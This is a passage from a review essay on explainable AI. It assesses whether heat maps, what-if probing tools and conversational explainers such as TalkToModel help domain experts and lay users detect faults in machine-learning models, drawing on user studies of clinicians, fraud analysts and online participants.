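None of the explanations led participants who weren't warned to reject the spurious model. Their median rating of 3 was significantly below the 4 that participants gave without an explanation, so the explanations may have caused some unease, but 3 is the middle of the scale. With training point ranking, even the normal model got a 3. Among participants who were warned, only those shown concept activation explanations rejected the spurious model, and the researchers found this effect only for visible shortcuts.

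The participants were not domain experts, and they did not change any decisions or the model. In practice, being warned about a fault is the hard part, because someone who already suspects that the model relies on a hospital tag can have an engineer paste tags onto a few images and see whether the output changes, or train the model to ignore them.

### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) responds directly to Adebayo and colleagues with the subtitle "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". It shows that the similarity measures are hard to interpret by comparing made-up ideal heat maps for a simple task with heat maps of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the ideal maps' 1.000. This also weakens the evidence for false alarms, since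 two maps can be similar for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

They propose training a classifier, in place of a human reader, to tell from explanations whether a model relies on a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 60 models. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

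The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. On a set of simple flat shapes, heat maps from integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and influential training examples scored between 0.80 and 0.89. On a set of three-dimensional shapes, the heat maps scored at least 0.98, even for images that had no shortcut and belonged to classes unrelated to it. In those cases, the researchers saw no sign that a person could use.

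Both papers can be right about heat maps, because a shortcut can change a model's explanations throughout in ways that software can detect and people cannot. But the classifier had a great advantage over any human reader, because it had learned from 140 models labelled with the correct answers, all for the same shortcut. A hospital that buys one model has no comparable set of labelled models, and its X-rays are much more complicated than these shapes. A developer could perhaps use the approach to screen models for common shortcuts, but then the software would find the fault, not the expert.

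In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) recommend a similar stand-in, but use it instead to choose which explanations to test with people. They train a model to do the user's task with the same information the user would have, including the explanation, and base the choice on the model's accuracy. They stress that such a model does not mimic human decisions.

### Clinicians and biased models

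Even when a heat map marks the wrong part of an image, the reader may not act on it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

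Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. For six more cases, they saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
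|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. When clinicians saw only the biased predictions, their accuracy fell, mainly because they diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. Adding the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

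The confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. But even with heat maps, clinicians did much worse with the biased model than without AI, so they cannot be relied on to correct for a biased model this way. The study was an online survey, its participants were younger than average, and radiologists might have read the maps better. Still, clinicians who treat patients are among the domain experts these tools are meant for.

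A heat map over the collarbones also requires the clinician to understand that the bright areas influenced the prediction, recognize that bones are not evidence of pneumonia, and discount the prediction accordingly. Even then, the clinician would know only that something was wrong. The map shows only which areas influenced the prediction, so the clinician would still have to guess that the model was using age.

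More recent medical research has not produced a clear success at finding faults. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map was not significant. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust, but the survey could not show whether the maps helped them.

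Some studies report a benefit from explanations, but participants in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) received only correct advice, so they had no faults to find. Better counter-evidence comes from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), which studied lay people reading radiology reports. Participants whose unaided answers were wrong switched to the correct answer when they saw the explanation for the AI's incorrect one. The paper interprets this as a sign that explanations prompt people to reflect on their own judgement. Such reflection can help with a single decision even if nobody works out what is wrong with the model.

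### Decisions at work

Fraud analysts have more practice with model outputs than most clinicians because checking them is their job. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied analysts who review purchases for a large online retailer. A model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves those scoring under 500 and rejects those above 617, and the analysts mainly review the ones in between.

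An earlier experiment with three of these analysts, by Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had credited explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. But half the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, against 15% in the retailer's real review queue, and every error counted the same. Amarasinghe and colleagues brought back the same analysts, restored the real rate of fraud and measured the money lost:

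percent dollar regret = 1 − (realised revenue / possible revenue)

On this measure, blocking an honest customer's $1,000 order costs a hundred times as much as blocking a $10 one. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. They saw the purchase details alone, the details with the model's score, or both with an explanation. Some explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees), and others were shams with random or irrelevant content. The researchers found no evidence that adding real explanations to the score improved decisions.

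The study had analysts do their usual task with real purchases, and its disagreement with the earlier experiment shows how much a result can depend on the choice of measure. But it included only three analysts, so it could have missed a benefit. The researchers also did not plant a fault in the model, so the study measures the quality of individual decisions and provides little evidence about whether the analysts learned about the model's weaknesses.

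Explanations can also make decisions worse. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied what would help conference organisers match papers to reviewers. As a substitute for that task, 271 online workers matched a summary to one of three news articles, each shown with a model's similarity score. The article with the highest score was always correct in the easy questions, but in the hard ones it was correct a third of the time, which is no better than chance, so a careful worker often had to overrule the model.

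Workers who saw scores with SHAP highlights, which marked the words that influenced the score, were less accurate than those who saw the scores alone. Highlights from a general summarising program made workers slower and less accurate. The researchers' own method, designed for the task, highlighted sentences and phrases similar to those in the summary and made workers faster and more accurate. Participants in every group with highlights overwhelmingly considered them helpful.

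Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on both the fraud and matching studies, give an example of what went wrong. The correct article was the only one that mentioned rising river levels, but SHAP did not visibly highlight that passage. The passage may have had little influence on the model's score, in which case SHAP made no error. When a model overlooks the decisive detail, an explanation of that model will tend to direct the reader away from it too.

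Chen and Talwalkar conclude that developers should replace general-purpose explanations with information designed for each task. This is good advice for supporting decisions, but it works less well for correcting the model. The successful highlights compared two documents and did not describe the model, so they could help a person override a bad match but not understand why the model had proposed it.

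### More correct attributions

If explanations fail because they describe the model badly, better methods should help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 online participants who had at least a bachelor's degree. Each trial showed a wavy line with a heat map over part of it. A simulated AI put the line in class A if a certain stretch contained a planted peak and in class B if it contained a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made that stretch hard to find without help.

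The heat map covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch, depending on the group. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines with feedback, then for 20 without. The table shows the results for the lines without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time, and how many people could describe the AI's rule afterwards.

| Overlap of heat map and relevant stretch | Correct predictions | Described the rule correctly |
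|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were significantly worse at 70% correctness than at 100%, with no meaningful further drop at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small improvements in an attribution method's correctness score are therefore hard to interpret, because they may not make a difference to users.

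Even with perfect heat maps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed close to guessing. The maps showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the answers, only 12 could describe the rule. The other 11 named a wrong pattern or none, which matters for correction because an engineer can't do much with a complaint about the wrong pattern. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted little better than chance.

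The researchers chose an abstract task so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A cardiologist reading a heartbeat trace would have such knowledge, and might do better or might see what they expected. The simulated AI always followed the right rule, so participants had no faults to find. Baer and colleagues suggest a future study that uses correct explanations of a flawed model.

### Noticing a fault and reporting it

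Studies that record only decisions cannot show why people accept a faulty model's predictions. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, a clinician who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia might have ignored the heat map, or seen that it highlighted the collarbones and assumed that the model was right to use them. The clinician might also have recognised the fault but still thought pneumonia likely for other reasons. The study would record all three cases as the same wrong diagnosis. If a clinician recognised the fault and overrode the prediction, the study would record a correct diagnosis, but that diagnosis alone would not inform the model's developers of the fault.

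The fraud analysts could express doubt by escalating a purchase to a senior colleague, who would research it further or contact the customer. But if an analyst saw from the SHAP scores that the model treated everyone who used a certain web browser as suspicious, an engineer would not learn about it from the escalation.

Ribeiro and colleagues dealt with the two problems in separate experiments. In the husky study, they asked students directly how the classifier worked, so anyone who had noticed the snow could say so. In the newsgroup study, they removed the words that workers marked. Neither experiment involved domain experts, and both used faults that an ordinary reader could recognise.

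People who overlook a fault need a hint about what to look for, or a way to test a suspicion on the model, while people who have found one need a way to report it in a form that an engineer can use. A button for rejecting a heat map would do little to help clinicians who saw nothing wrong with the collarbones.

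## Probing a model by changing its input

A loan officer who suspects that a model relies on the branch code can change only that code in one application and look at the new output. This is a what-if test, and the altered application is a counterfactual. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended this kind of direct query instead of inferences from scores.

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) introduced open-source software that lets model developers try hypothetical inputs and compare several models or groups of cases with little programming. Other interfaces let the user hide part of an input or state what must stay the same.

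### What each action tests

| Action | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change one feature | Does the output respond, and in which direction? | Halve an applicant's debt |
| Change several features together | Do they act in combination? | Change the branch code and the postcode |
| Hide part of the input | Does the output depend on that part? | Use only the patches that show a bird's beak |
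| Add a constraint | What else would have to change for a different answer? | Keep income fixed and look for an application that succeeds |

Feature Space Navigator, a tool from *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), has a slider for each feature, coloured to show the model's score at each value. This would let the plant scientist distinguish the models z and 4z − 3z², which gave fertiliser the same attribution. The colours on the fertiliser slider would show the score rising steadily for z, but for 4z − 3z² they would show it rising up to two thirds of the present amount and then falling.

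After each move, the tool recalculates the colours on all the sliders, which matters when features act together. Suppose the loan model refuses anyone who has either the failing branch's code or a postcode in its district. For an applicant with both, changing one alone makes no difference, because the other is enough for a refusal. An officer who changes the code can then see the postcode's effect on its slider, but if they put the code back before looking, they may conclude that neither feature matters.

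Edits can also produce cases that never occur. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes several clinical tools with what-if functions, including one that lets users set lab test values and see the predicted risk change. It warns that features such as blood pressure and heart rate often rise together. A clinician who raises only one may create a patient unlike any in the training data, and might then ask for a correction to behaviour that no real patient would trigger.

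One expert quoted in the paper wanted to adjust a patient's drugs and doses to see how the patient's blood pressure would respond. A what-if test shows only how the model's prediction changes. If doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, a model can learn to predict higher blood pressure from a higher dose, even though the drug lowers it. The test would correctly show the prediction rising with the dose, but an expert could wrongly conclude that the drug raises blood pressure.

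### Adding constraints

With sliders, the user has to search for a change that alters the model's answer. *ReasonX* automates this search by producing contrastive explanations, which describe inputs for which the model would give a different answer. The user narrows these down with constraints. In a loan version of the paper's small example, a model approves an application if income and savings, in some unit, add up to at least 5. It refuses an applicant with 2 of each.

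| What the user asks for | Answer |
|---|---|
| Any application that succeeds | Income + savings ≥ 5 |
| The same, with income unchanged | Savings ≥ 3 |
| The same, with the smallest possible change | Savings = 3 |
| Income unchanged, and approval also from a retrained model that requires a total of 6 | Savings ≥ 4 |

The last request could help a bank check a correction. Applicants with an income of 2 and savings of at least 3 but less than 4 would succeed under the old model and fail under the new one. A loan officer could judge whether that change was intended.

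Answers given as ranges may also be easier to learn from. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an online experiment, compared three types of explanation against no explanation: feature scores, single counterfactual values and ranges of counterfactual values. Only the ranges significantly improved participants' understanding of the model. The experiment did not test ReasonX.

Sometimes the constraints leave no solution. In a demonstration with two features, the user holds one fixed and ReasonX returns "No answer", which means no value of the second feature would produce the other class with at least 80% confidence. Someone moving a slider by hand could try many values and still not be sure of this. ReasonX rules out every value by checking each path through its model, which is a decision tree.

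For other kinds of model, ReasonX needs a tree that imitates the original. In one demonstration, a small tree agreed with the model it imitated on 92.1% of held-out cases, so an answer about the tree could be wrong about the model. ReasonX can test an answer by drawing 10,000 inputs that satisfy it and running the original model on them, but the sampling ignores correlations between features and may produce unrealistic cases.

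Users write their constraints in Python, and the researchers designed the tool for developers. They evaluated it through demonstrations and comparisons with other software, but did not measure users' accuracy or opinions. A domain expert would probably need a developer's help to use it.

### Choosing where a model looks

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* tested whether editing an explanation helps people judge a model's answers. The model, CHM-Corr, identifies the bird in a new photograph by finding the 50 most similar training photographs, dividing the new photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, and comparing these patches with those of the 50 training photographs. Its explanation shows five training photographs of the predicted species and marks the patches that match best.

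In the interactive version, CHM-Corr++, the user selects which patches the model compares and receives a new label and explanation. In one example, the model labels a bird "Summer Tanager" when the selected patches cover only its body. When the user adds the beak, the label changes to the correct one, "Cardinal". The edit tests whether the label depends on the choice of patches, which a single heat map cannot show.

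The 18 participants were experts in machine learning but not in birds, and most were master's or doctoral students. They made 1,400 decisions to accept or reject the model's original label, 560 with static explanations and 840 with editable ones. The researchers chose equal numbers of photographs with right and wrong labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Original label | Accuracy with static explanations | Accuracy with editable explanations |
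|---|---|---|
| All | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.749). The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +6 percentage points, so a moderate benefit or a moderate harm is still possible. Participants relied too heavily on the labels with either kind of explanation, accepting about 40% of the wrong ones.

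The researchers also grouped the results for editable explanations by what happened to the label. Participants tried about two selections of patches per photograph.

| Original label | Label after the edits | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.43% |

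Participants seem to have taken a label that stayed the same after their edits as a sign that the model was right. This helped them when the model was right but hurt them when it was wrong. When a wrong label stayed the same, they did little better than guessing, and worse than participants with static explanations did on wrong labels overall. Those photographs may have been harder, however, since whether the label changed depended on the photograph and on the patches people chose.

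A changed label was a useful but weak clue that the original label was wrong. Judging from the averages, the label changed for roughly a quarter of the correctly labeled photographs and more than half of the incorrectly labeled ones. Someone who rejected every label that changed and accepted all the others would have been right about 64% to 73% of the time, no better than the participants did.

The researchers offer two explanations for the lack of improvement. One is that the birds were mostly well centred and clearly visible, so the model was already using the right patches. The other is that choosing better patches often cannot correct the label. If none of the 50 candidates shows the right species, no selection can produce the right label. In one case, a user's edits to a photograph of a Chipping Sparrow changed the label from Baird's Sparrow to three other sparrow species in turn, but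 never to the right one.

The participants' lack of bird knowledge is another possible reason. A birdwatcher would know that the beak helps to separate a cardinal from a tanager, and would select it deliberately. They would also have a better idea of which of two labels to believe. The study therefore does not show whether editing would help domain experts. It also did not test whether users could correct the model, because their edits did not retrain it.

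### Unfamiliar cases

People may have more to contribute when a case differs from the training data, because the patterns the model learned may no longer hold. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with two sets of records on criminal defendants and one set of short biographies. They trained models only on defendants above a certain age (25 or 26) or on longer biographies. They then tested people and models on both similar cases and unfamiliar ones (younger defendants or shorter biographies). The table shows the accuracy of the models and of people working without help.

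| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: model | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The researchers divided each task's 1,296 online workers among six conditions. Static explanations used colour to show which features or words counted for or against the prediction. Interactive explanations also let workers change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see whether the prediction changed.

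Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any task, for familiar or unfamiliar cases. They also did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. But in both tasks about defendants, workers who had interactive explanations throughout were more likely to call the model's help useful than those who had static ones throughout, so someone who relied on users' opinions would have concluded that interactivity worked.

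Workers who had used interactive explanations also gave different reasons for their own predictions. In the pretrial task, they named age and type of offence more often and earlier convictions less often, although earlier convictions were more closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce people's existing biases, but they call this finding preliminary, and race was among the features most closely related to the outcome in the reoffending data.

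The experiment is a limited test of probing because all its models were weighted sums. Features do not interact in such models, so the coloured highlights already gave much of the information that a what-if test could provide. Probing should be most useful when the effect of one feature depends on the others. The workers were also lay people, and a judge or probation officer might have known better which changes to try.

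Users can understand how the controls work without knowing what to try. In a pilot study, 15 university students either hardly touched the controls or played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the main experiment, the researchers added a video and a reminder to use the controls, but they still found no gain in accuracy.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study with domain experts. Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used AICare, which predicts a patient's risk and lists the most influential factors. Clinicians can open the patient's measurements over time from each factor to check the model's explanation against the record, but they cannot vary the input or change the model.

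The clinicians reported a lower workload and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same as in the baseline condition. More confidence without more accuracy could make a clinician less likely to question a wrong prediction. Senior clinicians examined the data more actively than junior ones and used it to challenge the model. An interactive tool may therefore depend on users who already know enough to doubt the model.

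### What users said about probing

The studies of CHM-Corr++, AICare and Liu and colleagues' interfaces all measured accuracy. Panigrahi and colleagues collected only opinions and observations, but these help to explain why probing can be hard. Half of their 24 participants had experience of birdwatching, and half had experience of machine learning, in every combination. Besides the static version and the version that named parts of the bird, each participant tried two other kinds of interaction:

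- **Filtering.** A slider hid the less important parts of the explanation.
- **Counterfactual edits.** Six menus each changed one part of the bird, such as a red wing to a blue one, and the prediction and explanation changed in response.

Participants could probe the model only by editing its input, since filtering and naming parts just made the same explanation easier to read. Twenty participants found the edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning, and six used them to clear up confusion about a static explanation. But 12 found them overwhelming, and participants overall liked them less than the version that named the parts. The six menus could produce 64 different birds, and 11 participants struggled to tell which change had caused which effect.

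To cope, participants in 61 of 72 trials made one edit at a time and undid it before trying another. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that designers consider enforcing this and limit the number of possible edits. That would make each result easier to interpret, but it would hide effects like the one in the loan example, where either the branch code or the postcode is enough for the model to refuse an applicant. A designer could let users test single features first and then offer a few combinations that an engineer has found to matter.

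The researchers also warn that people might keep editing until an explanation matches what they already believe. The mock-ups could not test whether this happens or whether editing helps people find real faults.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) lets users vary the explanation instead of the input. Its tool shows results from LIME and two versions of SHAP side by side for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The user chooses a class and a set of features, and sees how each method's scores change with a feature's value. Squares on top show how many of the forest's if-then rules for that class involve each range of values.

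In a model of credit risk, for example, all three methods and the rules linked savings under 100 Deutschmarks to bad risk. For other instalment plans, the three methods agreed with each other but the rules indicated the opposite. Such a conflict shows an expert where to look more closely, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the model. The squares are based on the number of rules, so a rule that applies to almost nobody counts as much as one that applies to most applicants.

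Three experts, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data, tried the tool on a model that classifies disagreements between weather simulations and cloud observations. All three agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction and that the tool would help them avoid trusting the model too much, but the study did not test whether they were right. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure.

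In the last step of the researchers' workflow, the expert proposes changes to the data, the rules or the explanation method, but the researchers have not yet tested this step. The meteorological expert, the only one who knew the subject of the data, found it harder than the other experts did to relate the rules to the scores. The experts suggested adding a plain-language summary.

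## Asking a model questions in conversation

A slider helps only users who know which feature to change. In a conversation, a loan officer could type "Would this applicant succeed with half the debt?" and let the software choose the tool. The practitioners Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of dialogue. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that answers typed questions about any model that classifies the rows of a table.

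### How TalkToModel answers a question

Suppose the officer asks, "Which features mattered most for the refused applicants from this branch?" TalkToModel would take four steps.

1. Parse the question. A language model translates it into a command: keep the refused applicants from this branch, then list their most important features.
2. Choose and run an explanation method. The software selects those applicants and computes feature scores for them.
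3. Phrase the answer. The software inserts the results into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.
4. Keep the context. The software stores the command, so that the officer can next ask, "And for those under 30?"

The commands belong to a small language with operations for filtering data, changing values, scoring features, finding counterfactuals and listing errors. While the language model writes a command, the software blocks any continuation that would break the grammar, so every command runs, but it may still be the wrong one. To measure accuracy, Slack and colleagues had online workers rephrase questions about three datasets and counted how often the model's command exactly matched the correct one. The table gives the results for their best language model.

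| Dataset | Structure of the command appeared in training | New structure | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |
| Reoffending | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |

Language models have improved a lot since 2022, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the same kind of error can still happen. If the parser dropped the word "refused", the officer would get a correct answer about all the branch's applicants and might think it was about only the refused ones. TalkToModel's answers repeat the filter, so an attentive reader may notice the mistake. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe a newer system, the Explainability Assistant, in which a general-purpose language model chooses among 20 functions without special training. The system displays the chosen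 functions next to the answer, so the user can check what the software ran.

The second step has to deal with the disagreement between attribution methods. TalkToModel computes explanations with SHAP and with four settings of LIME, then tests each one by adding small random noise to the features it ranks highest. For a set of features S, the effect of the noise is

E(S) = average of | f(x) − f(x with noise on the features in S) |

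over 10,000 noisy copies of the input x. An explanation's score is the sum of E for its top feature, its top two features, and so on up to half of all the features. The user sees the explanation with the highest score. If two scores are nearly equal, the software prefers the explanation that changes less when the input changes slightly.

This score depends only on which features rank highest, so an explanation with all its signs reversed would score just as well. It also tests only small changes. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a split, so adding a little noise to a feature may not change the output even if that feature decided it. Choosing a single explanation also hides the disagreement between methods. If SHAP and LIME give the branch code opposite signs, an officer who sees only one of them misses a reason to test it.

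TalkToModel keeps context with commands that look up the last filter and the last operation. A user can say "those people" without describing the group again, but a mistake in the original filter carries over to every follow-up question.

None of the commands changes the model. When a user asks what would happen if patients' body mass index rose by 10, the software edits the patients' data and runs the same model again. In one example, this raised the share of patients over 30 predicted to have diabetes from 53.2% to 69.9%.

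One command is especially relevant to finding faults because it looks for patterns in the model's errors. In the same example, it identified a group of 53 patients over 30, defined by their body mass index, glucose level and family history, for whom the model was wrong 62.3% of the time. A feature attribution cannot show this pattern. However, the command needs the patients' true diagnoses, and it does not explain why the model fails.

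### Putting the answer into words

TalkToModel's prewritten sentences are repetitive, but they report the computed results exactly. Many later systems have a language model write the answer, which introduces new errors. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares one such text about a loan applicant with the SHAP and LIME scores in the language model's prompt. The text gave the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business venture as reasons for a high risk, although all three lowered the risk according to the scores. Of its four checkable claims, only the one about home ownership was right. It also left out the loan amount, which raised the risk.

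These errors can follow a pattern. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models, and each stated at least 90% of feature values correctly. But in 86% of their errors about the direction of an effect, the models presented a feature that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for an unfavourable decision. In a German credit dataset, 43% of the direction errors came from three facts that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account.

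Errors like these can hide a fault from an expert. A loan officer who learned that the model favours people without a checking account might suspect a problem in the model or its data. If the text states the effect backwards, the model's behaviour appears consistent with the officer's judgement, and the officer loses that reason to suspect a problem.

One remedy is to check the generated text against the SHAP output. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that does this by using a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the text. The system sends any mismatch back for correction. This can catch a reversed sign, but not a sentence that reports the score correctly and still leads the reader to a conclusion the score does not support.

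Barbu and colleagues avoid the problem by never showing the results to the language model. The model chooses the functions, and other software displays their output in fixed templates. This also keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the language model. But the model cannot use the results in later turns. If a doctor asks, "Why is the second one so high?", the model has no record of which feature came second.

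Even a good text may add little to SHAP scores. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested texts about a model that forecasts a household's electricity use, with language models standing in for readers as judges. In one task, the judges had to estimate the size of the forecast's error. Adding a text did not significantly change their accuracy, which was 41.7% with SHAP scores and the model's performance figures and 39.2% when they also had a text. In another task, texts made the judges less likely to flag unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs. The results might be different with human readers.

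### Finding information with a chatbot

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard that offered similar analyses of the same diabetes model. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists and medical scribes, and 13 machine learning professionals. Only two of the healthcare workers had done more than read about machine learning. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool, in random order, and could also choose "could not determine".

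| Participants | Measure | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers | Answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning professionals | Questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning professionals | Answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100.0% |

The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. Among healthcare workers, 73.3% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 53.8% of the professionals. One professional preferred to look at the data and draw their own conclusions.

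The study's large gains were in finding information. One question, for example, asked whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient's prediction. Nearly half the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for a single patient, which required participants to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. The study did not test whether participants knew what the scores meant, or ask them to override a prediction or correct the model.

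Barbu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with a heart disease model, giving their chatbot and dashboard the same explanation methods. The five participants, who included medical students, practising clinicians and public health researchers, had no clear favourite. They found the chatbot easier to start with, while the dashboard let them see information about one patient alongside information about the whole model. All three participants interviewed wanted a combination. Five people are too few to measure a difference in accuracy, but their answers suggest that the advantage in 2022 may have depended partly on the dashboard and the questions.

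### Overreliance on wrong advice

An explanation that is easy to obtain may also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied this with 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to five conditions:

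- the recommendation without explanations;
- a dashboard with explanations;
- a chatbot that users controlled with buttons and menus;
- a similar chatbot that also discussed the three features the participant considered most important;
- a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4 and accepted any typed question.

The dashboard and the chatbots offered the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and a what-if tool. The what-if tool made the dashboard partly interactive, so no group saw only static explanations.

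To measure overreliance, He and colleagues looked at cases in which the participant at first disagreed with the AI. If the participant was right, the best choice was to keep their own judgement:

score for rightly keeping one's judgement = (times the participant kept a right answer) / (times the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong)

A matching score measures how often participants who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer.

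| Condition | Final accuracy | Rightly switched to the AI's answer | Rightly kept own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot that discussed the participant's features | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Chatbot with a language model | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.059), but there was a large change in behaviour. People with explanations accepted more of the AI's recommendations, both right and wrong, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The score for rightly keeping one's own judgement fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the language model, and both drops were statistically significant. The cases where participants already had the right answer and gave it up matter most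 for finding faults.

Extra time with the explanations did not prevent this. The language-model group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 minutes for the dashboard group. The features the language-model group named as most important to their decisions also matched SHAP's ranking less well. He and colleagues interpret this as poorer understanding of the AI, although someone who understood the AI's reasons and disagreed with them would also get a low score. The researchers suspect that conversation makes people think they understand the system better than they do.

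The AI was wrong about only three of each participant's ten applications, so each person's score for keeping their judgement is based on at most three cases. The researchers added the language-model group after registering their plan for the study, which makes a replication more important. An experienced loan officer might defend a sound judgement more firmly than these lay participants did. Participants could override the AI's recommendation on an application, but nothing they typed changed the AI.

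Asking follow-up questions doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 77 people working with a chatbot in which researchers had planted plausible misinformation. Some of those who relied on it heavily had doubts and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted the wrong answer. A follow-up question may only produce a longer defence of the error, whereas checking the applicant's records would provide independent evidence.

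### Making up for a model's errors

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps people recognise and allow for a model's systematic errors. The researchers deliberately trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals from too little data, so that it learned implausible patterns such as higher demand in strong wind. A plot for each feature showed how much that feature's value raised or lowered the prediction.

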